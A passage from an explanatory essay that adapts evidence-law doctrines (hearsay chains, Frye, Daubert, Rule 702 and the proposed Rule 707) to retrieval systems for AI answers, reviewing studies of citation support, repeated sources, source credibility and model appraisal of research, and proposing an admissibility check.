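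The reason for the rule is also weaker here. A court excludes the officer's account partly to make the party bring the neighbor, but a retrieval system can't call anyone to testify. However, it can often follow a claim back to an earlier document, which is a way of testing the claim without cross-examination. The most useful part of hearsay law for retrieval is therefore Rule 805, with its requirement to examine each link separately. The newspaper story might have four links:

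| Link | What can go wrong | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients to trial report | Patients misremember how often they had cramps | See whether they kept a daily diary |
| Trial reports to review | The reviewers count one trial twice | Compare trial registration numbers |
| Review to newspaper | The reporter leaves out that the trials covered only older adults | Fetch the review |
| Newspaper to AI answer | The model adds a claim that the story does not contain | Compare the answer with the story |

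When a claim is repeated from one source to another, a mistake at any step reaches the user. If each of four steps preserves the claim correctly 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the claim is still correct after all four about 81 percent of the time.

### From the page to the answer

The link from the page to the answer is the easiest to test, because the system has both texts. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested it in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they ran 55,393 Google searches for trending queries, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview. They used a language model to split the Overviews into factual claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages its Overview cited.

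| Finding | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page clearly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| The cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up 11.0 percent of the claims. For instance, one Overview said that Artemis II would orbit the Moon, but according to its sources, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another said that readers could buy Coachella festival tickets on the website AXS, which none of its sources mentioned. That claim may still be true, since the test measures support and not accuracy.

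A typical Overview makes about 13 claims, so a rate of one unsupported claim in nine averages more than one per Overview. But 42 percent of the Overviews had no unsupported claims, and in about 3 percent, more than half the claims were unsupported.

The true rate is probably lower than 11 percent. Xu and colleagues did not collect the text of cited posts and videos on social media, which may have supported some of the claims. If those sources supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Some pages, especially weather forecasts, had also changed by the time the researchers collected them. However, the test would not have caught a citation attached to the wrong sentence, because it counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the Overview supported it. The verdicts seem sound, since human reviewers agreed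 with 98 of the 100 sampled.

Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of the sources had little to do with whether the claims matched them. An admissibility standard that let in only excellent pages would therefore leave most of the mismatches in place, and the system would still need a separate check of the answer against the pages.

Another audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), looked at Google's AI Overviews on medical questions. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised. The audit identified 24,060 statements but could score only 12,175 against a cited source. The rest had no citation or had one that the researchers could not fully check. If a system cited a source for every factual sentence, researchers could at least test whether the source supported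 it.

### From the page to its origin

Tracing the earlier links is harder, because pages often don't indicate where their claims came from. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common copying is in a random sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. They used software to compare overlapping five-word sequences and found that 18.9 percent of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true figure must be higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and many near-copies were outside it.

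The researchers then classified 150 of the matching pairs. In 52, both articles came from the same news agency. In 40, the outlets had the same owner, and in 22 one outlet had licensed the material. Eight pairs reproduced the same press release and one came from an aggregator. The other 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login notices. Nearly all of this copying is ordinary business practice, and a reader who sees the same report in five papers may not know that one reporter wrote it.

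As in the gun case, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by its likelihood ratio, given the evidence already counted. Suppose the prior odds that magnesium relieves cramps are 1 to 4, a probability of 0.20, and that a report from a certain kind of source has a likelihood ratio of 3. If three such sources reached the claim separately, each multiplies the odds by 3, which raises them to 27 to 4, a probability of about 0.87. If two of them copied the first and would have done so whether or not it was right, their ratios are 1, and the odds rise only to 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43.

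| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.43 |
| One source and two copies | 1/4 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Three independent sources | 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75 | 0.87 |

A system that treats the copies as independent will therefore assign a probability of 87 percent to the claim that magnesium works, when the correct figure is 43 percent. Its answer will be that magnesium works, although the evidence slightly suggests that it doesn't.

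A copy can add information if an editor checks the story before reprinting it. Suppose two editors do this, and each reprints 80 percent of the true stories they receive and 60 percent of the false ones. Each reprint has a ratio of 0.80/0.60, or about 1.33. If the editors check separately, the odds become 0.75 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 1.33, which is a probability of 0.57. This is well above 0.43 but much closer to the figure for one source than to the figure for three.

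In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exactly how much agreement among three reports from one source is worth when the reports share some of that source's error. In their model, each report is right 65 percent of the time. When all three agree, they are worth 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are exact copies. They are worth 1.70 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3 and 1.27 if it is 0.6, so even a modest shared origin removes much of the value of the second and third reports.

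### Source type and repetition

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether language models respond more to a claim's source or to its repetition. They used 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. To keep the models from relying on their training, the researchers took fictional people, buildings, products and other things from the existing NeoQA dataset and altered facts about them. Each of the 7,440 conflict pairs consists of two tables about the same fictional thing that differ in one fact, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions.

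The sources were invented too, and came in four types: government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users. For each pair, the researchers first measured the probability that the model gave to version A when neither table had a source. They then attributed the tables to two sources and measured the probability again. The effect of the sources is

P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

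This subtraction removes any tendency to favor one version for other reasons. The researchers also presented each pair in both orders, because models often favor the first or last option.

All 13 models favored a table with a source over a table without one. When both tables had sources, the models overall favored government most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 favored both government and newspapers over both individuals and social media users. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. The tables gave the models no good way to decide, but most chose an answer even when they could respond that the question could not be answered.

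This order, which looks sensible, did not hold when claims were repeated. The researchers paired a claim from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. The table shows how far each presentation moved the average model toward the social media claim.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 |
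| One table attributed to both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

In the first and third cases, all the models came to favor the social media claim over the government's. The same user repeating the same table is no reason to change an answer, though a second user might be. In the second row, where the text appeared only once, the models largely ignored the extra user. They seem to have responded to how often the words appeared in the prompt much more than to how many people posted them.

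An instruction to assess the sources and disregard "simple repetition" reduced the effect, but in most cases not by enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then tried training. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, and kept one unchanged as the teacher. The other, the student, learned to minimize

0.2 × D(teacher, student) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

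where D measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The teacher never sees a repeated table. The first term keeps the student's responses to ordinary prompts the same, and the second teaches it to respond to repeated tables as though they appeared once.

Training used only newspapers and individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. The trained model was also instructed to consider credibility. When claims from government agencies and social media users conflicted, the effect of repetition fell 78 percent, from 33.2 to 7.2 points. When a government claim conflicted with a repeated claim that had no source, the effect fell 79 percent, and the model kept about 73 percent of its original preference for the government.

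This is a promising result for one small model under artificial conditions. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and identical tables are much easier to recognize as repeats than two news stories are. As Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, a system could have deleted the duplicate table in their test, which would be harder with real documents. Favoring governments over individuals also does not always lead to the truth, since an individual may be an expert or a witness and a government may have a reason to lie.

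### Tests on newer models

The models in *Whose Facts Win?* date from 2024 and early 2025. Later tests suggest that stronger models handle repetition better, but only under some conditions. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found four distinct patterns of response to repeated statements in simulated social media feeds and attributed them to how developers trained the models. Model size alone doesn't seem to explain the differences.

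Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The table shows how often each model accepted them. The last column gives the results when a note told the models that all three copies were reprints of a single wire story.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three wordings | Three copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
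| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted claims only slightly more often from three identical copies than from one report, and the difference could be due to chance. But it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, although new wording doesn't make a source independent. When the note was included, it accepted none of the claims, and it rejected true claims as well. It should have accepted about 64 percent, as it did with a single report, because three copies of one story are no stronger evidence than one report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false.

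A model can recognize that two papers share an origin and still count them as independent evidence. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using clinical trials, which often lead to several papers. The STRIVE trial of the migraine drug erenumab produced a main report and a later analysis, and ARISE was a separate trial of the same drug. When the researchers showed GPT-5.5 the main STRIVE report and asked which of the other two papers was independent of it, the model chose ARISE all ten times. But when asked in separate conversations to assess the evidence for the drug, it counted the later STRIVE analysis as independent support all five times. The results were the same for two other treatments.

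The model made this mistake when a new paper reported new numbers from patients the first paper had already covered, but not with exact duplicates, which it treated as adding nothing. When the prompt included study identifiers and an instruction to combine reports from the same trial, GPT-5.5 stopped making the mistake in both cases tested and still gave credit to the independent trials. The same change did not help two smaller models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. The sample covers only 14 medical topics, and only a few involve shared trials, so it can't show how common the error is.

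Shao and colleagues tested models from late 2026 under much more favorable conditions. Each prompt contained six reports from two sources and explained exactly how the reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three exact copies about as much weight as 2.9 independent reports.

The researchers then told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. This is correct for exact copies, but it discards evidence when reports have the same source label but unrelated errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 such cases, and their answers went from nearly perfect to typically wrong by about 0.2. Haiku's answers improved when the reports were copies and got worse when they were not. A rule that every source counts once can therefore harm a strong model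 that already weighs the evidence properly when told how the documents are related, though models are not given that information on the open web.

### Grouping documents by origin

A system could itself group documents that share an origin before the model reads anything, but grouping mistakes can change how much a source influences the answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, varied how documents were grouped while keeping their content the same. Splitting one source into several records raised its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging separate sources lowered their influence by 9 to 32 points.

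Finding exact copies is easy. The software that Metales and colleagues used caught 92 percent of lightly edited reprints. They also had three language models each rewrite the same 200 articles, and it caught none of the 600 rewrites, because it looks for shared wording. They therefore tried a second test, based on the idea that a rewrite keeps most of the original's details while independent reporting usually adds new ones. The test calculates

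novelty = names, numbers and quotations that are new in the later article / all those in the later article

and treats the later article as a copy if the result is below 0.4. This caught between 81 and 91 percent of the rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports.

The test did much worse on human journalism. Reporters who work from a wire story or a press release usually add some names and figures, and the test detected only 17 percent of such articles. The newspaper story about magnesium could easily pass as independent of the review if the reporter had added a quotation from a local doctor.

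Even imperfect grouping helped. In a simulation that inserted false claims into real news articles, phi4 accepted 57 to 67 percent of the repeated false claims when given every report. When given one report from each group, it accepted 9 percent if the repeats were copies, 14 percent if they were rewrites, and 34 percent if the rewrites included invented details. With grouping, it also accepted slightly fewer true claims.

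Requiring two separate groups before accepting a claim worked badly without a model to judge the claims. If software misses 8 percent of copies and a false story has ten of them, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.92<sup>10</sup>, or 57 percent. The missed copy then looks like a second source. More copies make this more likely, so someone can improve a false claim's chance of being accepted by posting it many times. MIRAGE's requirement that claims come from two domains would have the same weakness. In the simulation, the two-group requirement also blocked half of the true claims because only one source had reported them.

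Identifiers are better evidence of a claim's origin than wording. Two papers with the same trial registration number describe the same trial, even if their titles differ, and an agency credit at the top of a news story shows who wrote it. A system can collect these identifiers when it indexes a page. Most blogs, forum posts and shop pages have none, so the system has to follow links, compare dates and details, and treat the origin as unknown if it finds nothing. Five pages of unknown origin that make the same claim could represent anywhere from one to five independent sources, and a cautious system would start by counting them as one.

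## Testing how a source reached its conclusion

After tracing a claim to its origin, a system still has to decide whether the original work can support the claim. Suppose the newspaper story leads back to the medical review and the shop's page to the manufacturer's study. Both are research on magnesium, and they disagree. Courts face this problem with expert witnesses, who may give opinions about events they never saw. Jurors often can't tell whether an expert's method is sound, so the judge first decides whether it is sound enough for them to hear the testimony.

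### From Frye to Daubert

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to admit the results of an early lie detector that measured blood pressure because the technique had not "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". Most American courts used this test for new scientific evidence over the next 70 years. Judges only had to find out what specialists thought of a technique, without evaluating it themselves.

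Federal courts dropped the test after the Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* in 1993. Two children had serious birth defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused malformations. The families had eight experts, who relied on animal and test-tube studies, the drug's chemical structure and new analyses of the published data. The lower courts excluded the new analyses because nobody had published or peer-reviewed them.

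The Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence do not require general acceptance. Under Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony, the judge must instead make sure that scientific evidence is both relevant and reliable. The Court suggested five things to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
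- whether there are standards for how to use it
- whether specialists generally accept it

None of these is decisive. Peer review makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw, for instance, but some good work is too new or too specialized to publish.

Evidence must also "fit" the question. In the Court's example, the study of the moon's phases can show whether a certain night was dark, but not that someone was likely to behave irrationally that night, unless there is good evidence that a full moon has that effect. Similarly, a well-run trial of magnesium in pregnant women may reveal little about cramps in older men.

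The Court admitted that a judge acting as gatekeeper will sometimes keep "authentic insights and innovations" from the jury. It accepted this because a trial has to end, while scientists can go on revising their conclusions. Chief Justice Rehnquist agreed that *Frye* no longer applied but thought judges had no duty to become "amateur scientists". He added that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on its "falsifiability". The families lost again under the new test when the case went back to the appeals court.

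### Joiner and Kumho Tire

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told judges to examine an expert's methods and leave the conclusions alone. The Court made this distinction much less strict in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker, had worked with transformer fluid that contained toxic chemicals called PCBs. He developed lung cancer, and his experts said PCBs had probably contributed. The trial judge found a problem with each study they cited.

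| Study | Why it did not support the experts |
|---|---|
| Infant mice | Researchers injected massive doses, and the mice developed a different cancer |
| Workers at an Italian factory | The researchers themselves saw no grounds for linking the lung cancer deaths to the plant |
| Workers at a Monsanto PCB plant | The rise in lung cancer deaths was not statistically significant |
| Workers at a Norwegian cable company | The study concerned mineral oil and did not mention PCBs |
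| A group in Japan exposed to PCBs | They had also been exposed to other possible carcinogens, including toxic rice oil |

The Court upheld the exclusion, ruling that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". It also held that appeals courts should overturn such rulings only for an abuse of discretion. Two trial judges could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same studies, and both decisions could stand.

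In *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court considered experts who are not scientists. A tire blew out, the vehicle overturned and a passenger died. An engineer who had examined the tire by sight and touch blamed a defect. The Court held that the judge's duty to screen experts extends to "technical" and "other specialized" knowledge, and that *Daubert*'s list is flexible and need not apply to every expert. Experts must be as rigorous in court as they would be in their ordinary work, which Berger, in *The Supreme Court's Trilogy on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, calls the "intellectual rigor" test. The engineer did not meet this test. The tire was old, worn and badly patched, and the judge had good reason to doubt that the engineer could rule out misuse just by looking at it.

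*Kumho Tire* is useful for retrieval because most web pages are not scientific papers. A mechanic's guide to brake noise has no error rate or peer review, but a system can still check whether the mechanic did what a careful mechanic would do.

### Rule 702 since 2023

An amendment in 2000 turned these decisions into requirements that an expert's testimony rest on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. Capra (2024), the reporter for the committee that drafts the rules, explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* why the committee had to return to the subject. Many judges were treating thin data and misapplied methods as questions of weight and leaving them to the jury. They could find support in *Daubert* itself, which recommends cross-examination as the remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence.

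Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony meets every requirement. Under the revised last requirement, the expert's opinion itself must reflect a reliable application of the method, so a judge can exclude an opinion that goes further than the method can support.

Capra had wanted an explicit ban on overstatement. In his review of reported federal criminal cases, he found that forensic experts had overstated their conclusions in about a quarter of the cases. The Justice Department opposed the ban, and some committee members feared that lawyers would argue over words such as "definitely" in nearly every case.

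Retrieval systems can repeat the mistake that led to the amendment. If a designer tells a model to "consider the quality of each study", a study with no described method still reaches the model, which may or may not discount it. The amended rule puts the burden on the party offering the evidence. A system that did the same would exclude the manufacturer's summary until someone described the study's method.

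### What became of Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert witness relies on AI. Which rule applies is less clear when a police officer runs a face-recognition program and reports the match without knowing how the program works. The committee proposed a new Rule 707, under which "machine-generated" evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standards whenever the same opinion from a human would count as expert testimony.

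According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admissible without an expert to explain it.

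In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to recommend the rule for now. It revised the draft to cover only "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side. An expert would ordinarily have to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional cases other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. In June the committee's parent body also chose not to act and sent the rule back for more study.

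The rule is therefore neither adopted nor formally abandoned. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that the proposal "did not survive" public comment. That is true of the original wording, but the committee has kept a revised version. Bellin's article, according to its title, offers a "hearsay solution" instead. The committee doubts that the hearsay rule applies, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI system.

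### Questions for a study, a survey or a forecast

A retrieval system could apply versions of most of the legal tests to a source. Some require only the document itself, but others require records from elsewhere.

| Legal test | Question | What the text may show | What needs an outside record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Could the result have gone against the claim? | A comparison group, a stated hypothesis | Registration before the study began, attempts to repeat it |
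| Peer review | Has anyone independent checked it? | The name of a journal | The journal's own page, retractions, published criticism |
| Error rate | How far off could it be? | Sample size, margin of error | Results of repeat studies, a forecaster's past record |
| Standards | Did the researchers follow a fixed procedure? | A description of the procedure | The plan they registered |
| General acceptance | Do specialists accept the method? | Only the researchers' own account | Reviews and professional guidelines |
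| Fit | Does it concern the user's question? | Who took part, what dose they took | Usually nothing |
| Application | Does the conclusion go beyond the data? | The data and the conclusion | Usually nothing |

The last two rows suit language models best. The judge in *Joiner* compared what each study found with what the experts said it showed, and a model can do the same when it has the full text. If it has only an abstract or press release, it should fetch the study before answering the questions.

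The first row shows why text is often not enough. Suppose magnesium does nothing, and the manufacturer measures 20 outcomes, such as the number of cramps, their length and the hours of sleep lost. If each has a 5 percent chance of looking statistically significant by luck, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 percent. The manufacturer can then publish a paper on that outcome alone, which may look the same as one from an honest study that measured a single outcome. Only a registration that named the main outcome before the trial would reveal the difference.

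Retractions are easier to check because Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly articles, distributes a free database of retractions. A system should look up an article's identifier in that database rather than search the text for the word "retracted", since a copy on another website may not carry a retraction notice.

For a survey, the error rate that appears in the text can be badly misleading. Suppose the shop emails 10,000 customers and 2,000 reply, of whom 80 percent say that magnesium helped. The usual margin of error is

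1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000)

or about 1.8 percentage points, which looks impressive. But this formula covers only the luck of random sampling, and these customers chose whether to reply. If only 30 percent of the 8,000 others would have said that it helped, the true figure for all the customers is 40 percent. The useful questions are how the surveyors chose people and how many answered. A careful survey report includes both, and if this one doesn't, the system has no good reason to trust its margin of error.

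A forecast needs a date and an outcome that someone can check. "Demand for magnesium will stay strong" could never clearly fail, so it does badly on testing. The error rate of a checkable forecast has to come from the forecaster's record, because the text of the latest forecast doesn't show it. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 90 percent and is right 60 percent of the time scores 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81, or 0.33. This overconfident forecaster would do better by saying 50 percent every time, which would score 0.25.

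### GRADE ratings in medicine

Medical researchers have their own way of asking these questions. GRADE, a system that many guideline writers and reviewers use, rates how certain the evidence is for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers watch what happens without assigning treatments, usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

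- risk of bias, such as patients who knew which pill they were taking
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, when the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from those in question
- imprecision, usually because there were too few patients
- publication bias, when studies with disappointing results seem to be missing

They can also raise it, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

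In GRADE, indirectness is close to the legal idea of fit, and risk of bias covers much of what a judge means by an unreliable method. However, GRADE rates all the studies of an outcome together, while a judge usually rules on one expert at a time. Publication bias is nearly impossible to detect in a single paper, so a system that screens papers one by one will miss it.

GRADE is also a system of weight, so very low certainty evidence stays in the review with a warning, and a guideline panel may still act on it if there is nothing better. It is a more flexible version of the rules of weight that Barzun defends, because the type of study sets only the starting point for the certainty rating. A retrieval system could use the rating as a rule of sufficiency by requiring at least moderate certainty before it states a medical claim without qualification.

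Many reviews publish their GRADE ratings, so the system can often read a rating instead of producing one. It has to match the rating to the right outcome, since a review may report high-certainty evidence on how often cramps occur and very low-certainty evidence on side effects.

### How well judges apply the tests

Rehnquist's worry about amateur scientists turned out to be reasonable. For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 400 state trial judges, designed to be representative. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers. But when asked to explain how they would apply *Daubert*'s criteria, only 5 percent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4 percent of error rates. They gave more weight to general acceptance than to the other criteria.

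A survey can't show how judges rule, and some judges might understand a flaw in a real study better than an abstract term. Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested this in an experiment published in 2000, giving 144 Florida judges a description of a psychological study from a harassment case. Some judges read about a sound version of the study, and others about a version with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. Neither the flaws nor peer review significantly affected whether the judges would admit the study.

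If judges apply the criteria this poorly, the choice between *Frye* and *Daubert* may not matter much in practice. Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon tested this in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?* (2005). A defendant sued in state court can sometimes move the case to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. If *Daubert* is stricter, defendants in *Frye* states have an extra reason to move, and that reason disappears when their state adopts *Daubert*. Connecticut adopted it in 1997, while New York kept *Frye*. Cheng and Yoon compared changes in the two states' rates of removal to federal court and found no significant effect from Connecticut's switch.

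This evidence is indirect because it depends on what defense lawyers believed about the two standards, but it suggests that judges may apply about the same scrutiny whatever the test is called. Designers have as much reason to doubt that better wording in a prompt will improve a model's assessment of studies, though they can easily test this by running both versions.

In *Psychological Assessments in Legal Contexts* (2019), Tess Neal and colleagues reviewed 364 tests that psychologists reported using in legal cases. About 90 percent had undergone some empirical testing, but Neal and colleagues could clearly identify only 67 percent as generally accepted, and only about 40 percent had generally favorable reviews of their technical quality. General acceptance was only weakly related to quality.

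In 372 court cases that involved such tests, lawyers challenged the evidence in 5.1 percent and won about a third of the time, so fewer than 2 cases in 100 ended in exclusion. Lawyers almost never challenged the most doubtful tests. The problem is therefore partly that judges wait for objections that lawyers rarely make. A retrieval system can check every source without waiting for an objection, with little extra work.

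### How well language models appraise research

A language model can probably define an error rate better than most of the judges in Gatowski's survey, but applying the idea to a particular study is harder. In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (2025), Angelika Eisele-Metzger and colleagues had Claude 2 assess 100 randomized trials with RoB 2, a standard tool that covers five kinds of bias and ends in an overall judgment. They compared its answers with those in Cochrane's published reviews of medical evidence, which are known for being careful.

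The model's overall judgment matched the reviewers' for 41 percent of the trials. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.22, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest on selective reporting, with a kappa of 0.10. Readers most need the registered plan when judging selective reporting, because writers seldom mention the results they left out.

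The human judgments are an unreliable standard, though. In a 2020 study by Silvia Minozzi and colleagues, four reviewers applied RoB 2 independently, and the kappa for their overall judgments was only 0.16. That figure is not strictly comparable with Claude 2's score, but a model that disagrees with one set of reviewers may be no worse than another set. Claude 2 is also from 2023, and current models are far stronger, so its score is weak evidence of how well they would do.

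Better reasoning cannot make up for a missing record of a retraction. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues chose 217 prominent articles that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns, and had ChatGPT 4o-mini evaluate the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 evaluations mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the articles received fairly high scores. This was a small model, and a larger one might retain information about some famous retractions from its training. But no model's training data would include a retraction from last week, while a database lookup would catch it regardless of the model's size.

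A model can also have the right fact about a study and fail to use it. GPT-5.5 did this when Krishna and colleagues gave it two papers from the same migraine trial.

A model that grades studies produces the kind of opinion that draft Rule 707 covers, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules lists checks that would suit it well. A judge would ask whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, whether people independent of the developer had evaluated it, and whether its records would let someone reproduce the output. The committee writes in its note that the judge should usually exclude a system's results if nobody can explain how it reaches them. Validation studies that show a low error rate can overcome this problem.

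A designer could borrow Kovera and McAuliff's method for the validation by taking a set of sound studies, making a second version of each with one serious flaw, and measuring how often the model rejects the flawed version and accepts the sound one. The designer knows where the flaws are, so the test doesn't depend on disputed human ratings. Some of the flaws should be detectable only through a registry or a retraction database, because otherwise the test would reward a model that reads carefully but never looks anything up.

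### Cheng's consensus rule

In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), Edward Cheng argues that courts ask judges and juries the wrong question, because people without training can't reliably judge whether an expert is right about a technical matter, and no amount of gatekeeping will change this. He proposes that courts defer to the relevant community of experts. For example, a jury would decide whether specialists believe that Bendectin causes birth defects, rather than deciding for itself whether it does.

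Cheng's rule resembles *Frye* but goes further, because the expert community's view would settle the technical question. Under *Frye*, general acceptance gets a technique into court, but the jury may still reject the expert's conclusion. *Daubert* would have been a fairly easy case under Cheng's rule, given the 30 published studies on one side. Expert witnesses would testify about what their field believes instead of what they personally think.

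One serious objection to the proposal is that somebody has to choose the community. Capra reports that nearly all forensic disciplines rely on subjective judgment and on basic premises that nobody has established empirically. A community made up of people who practice such a method will presumably accept it, but one that includes statisticians may not. Choosing between the two groups requires an opinion about the method, which the rule was meant to avoid. Neal and colleagues' finding that general acceptance was only weakly related to quality also weighs against the proposal.

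Experts also have no shared view on many questions that courts must decide. Engineers may agree on how tires fail in general, but only a few will have seen the tire in *Kumho Tire*. A consensus can also be weaker than it looks if hundreds of specialists all rely on the same two trials. Finally, a consensus can be wrong, and under a rule of deference, courts would be slow to notice new findings that contradict it.

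Some of these objections are less serious for a retrieval system because, unlike a jury, it doesn't have to reach a verdict. It can report that most specialists believe one thing and that a recent trial found another. It can also defer to specialists on a general question, such as whether magnesium prevents cramps, and leave the user's own case to their doctor.

Language models are also good at the kind of reading that deference requires. Finding what a guideline recommends is much easier than judging the trials behind it, and a reader can check the answer against the text. Cheng's argument from incompetence is weaker for a strong model than for a jury, since the model may know a good deal of statistics. But specialists have often seen things the model can't, such as unpublished data and how their colleagues' earlier results held up.

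The main danger is that the system will mistake its search results for the expert community. Of the six magnesium pages, the shop, the manufacturer and the man on the forum favor magnesium, while the review and the newspaper story do not. A count of pages would favor magnesium by three to two, although the story only repeats the review and none of the three supporters is an independent specialist. The system would have to look for documents written to record what specialists think, such as professional guidelines, systematic reviews and surveys of researchers. It should also check their dates, since a guideline from 2015 can't reflect a trial from 2026.

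I think deferring to a recent document of this kind is the better default when one exists, as long as the system also checks for retractions and newer studies. Most questions have no such document. For example, no panel will have reviewed last night's election or whether a particular phone overheats. In those cases, the system has to judge the methods itself, using whatever outside records it can find.

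## Building an admissibility check into a retrieval system

A designer can combine the tests of provenance, repetition and method into one check that runs after the search and before the model writes its answer. Several research teams have built checks at this point, but most test whether a passage is relevant or supports a claim, and few test whether its source is fit to prove that claim.

### The steps

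A gatekeeper, separate from the model that answers, would do the following:

1. Draft an answer from all the fetched pages, split it into separate claims, and discard the draft.
2. Identify each page's role for each claim. A page may report its author's own data or experience, repeat someone else's, give an opinion, or advertise.
3. Test provenance: who published the page, when, and whether the text has changed.
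4. Trace repetition. Follow links, names and study numbers back to the origin of the claim, fetch the original, and group the pages that share it.
5. Test the method if the claim needs it. Whether a treatment works depends on how someone tested it, but a pharmacy's opening hours need no such test.
6. For each claim, admit the page, admit it for a limited purpose, or exclude it.
7. Log the ruling, the reason and the exact text behind it.
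8. Give the answering model only the admitted passages, with their limits. If none remains for a claim, have the model state that the system found no adequate evidence.
9. Compare the finished answer with the admitted passages and remove anything they don't support.

The draft in step 1 comes from unchecked pages, so it serves only to list claims the answer might make. A bad page can add a claim to the list, but that claim still needs admitted evidence.

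Each test can end in a pass, a fail or an unknown, and the designer must decide in advance how to treat unknowns. An unknown on the method test should usually count against the page, as it does under the amended Rule 702. If the provenance test ends in an unknown, the system should look for other evidence first, because a genuine leak often has no clear origin.

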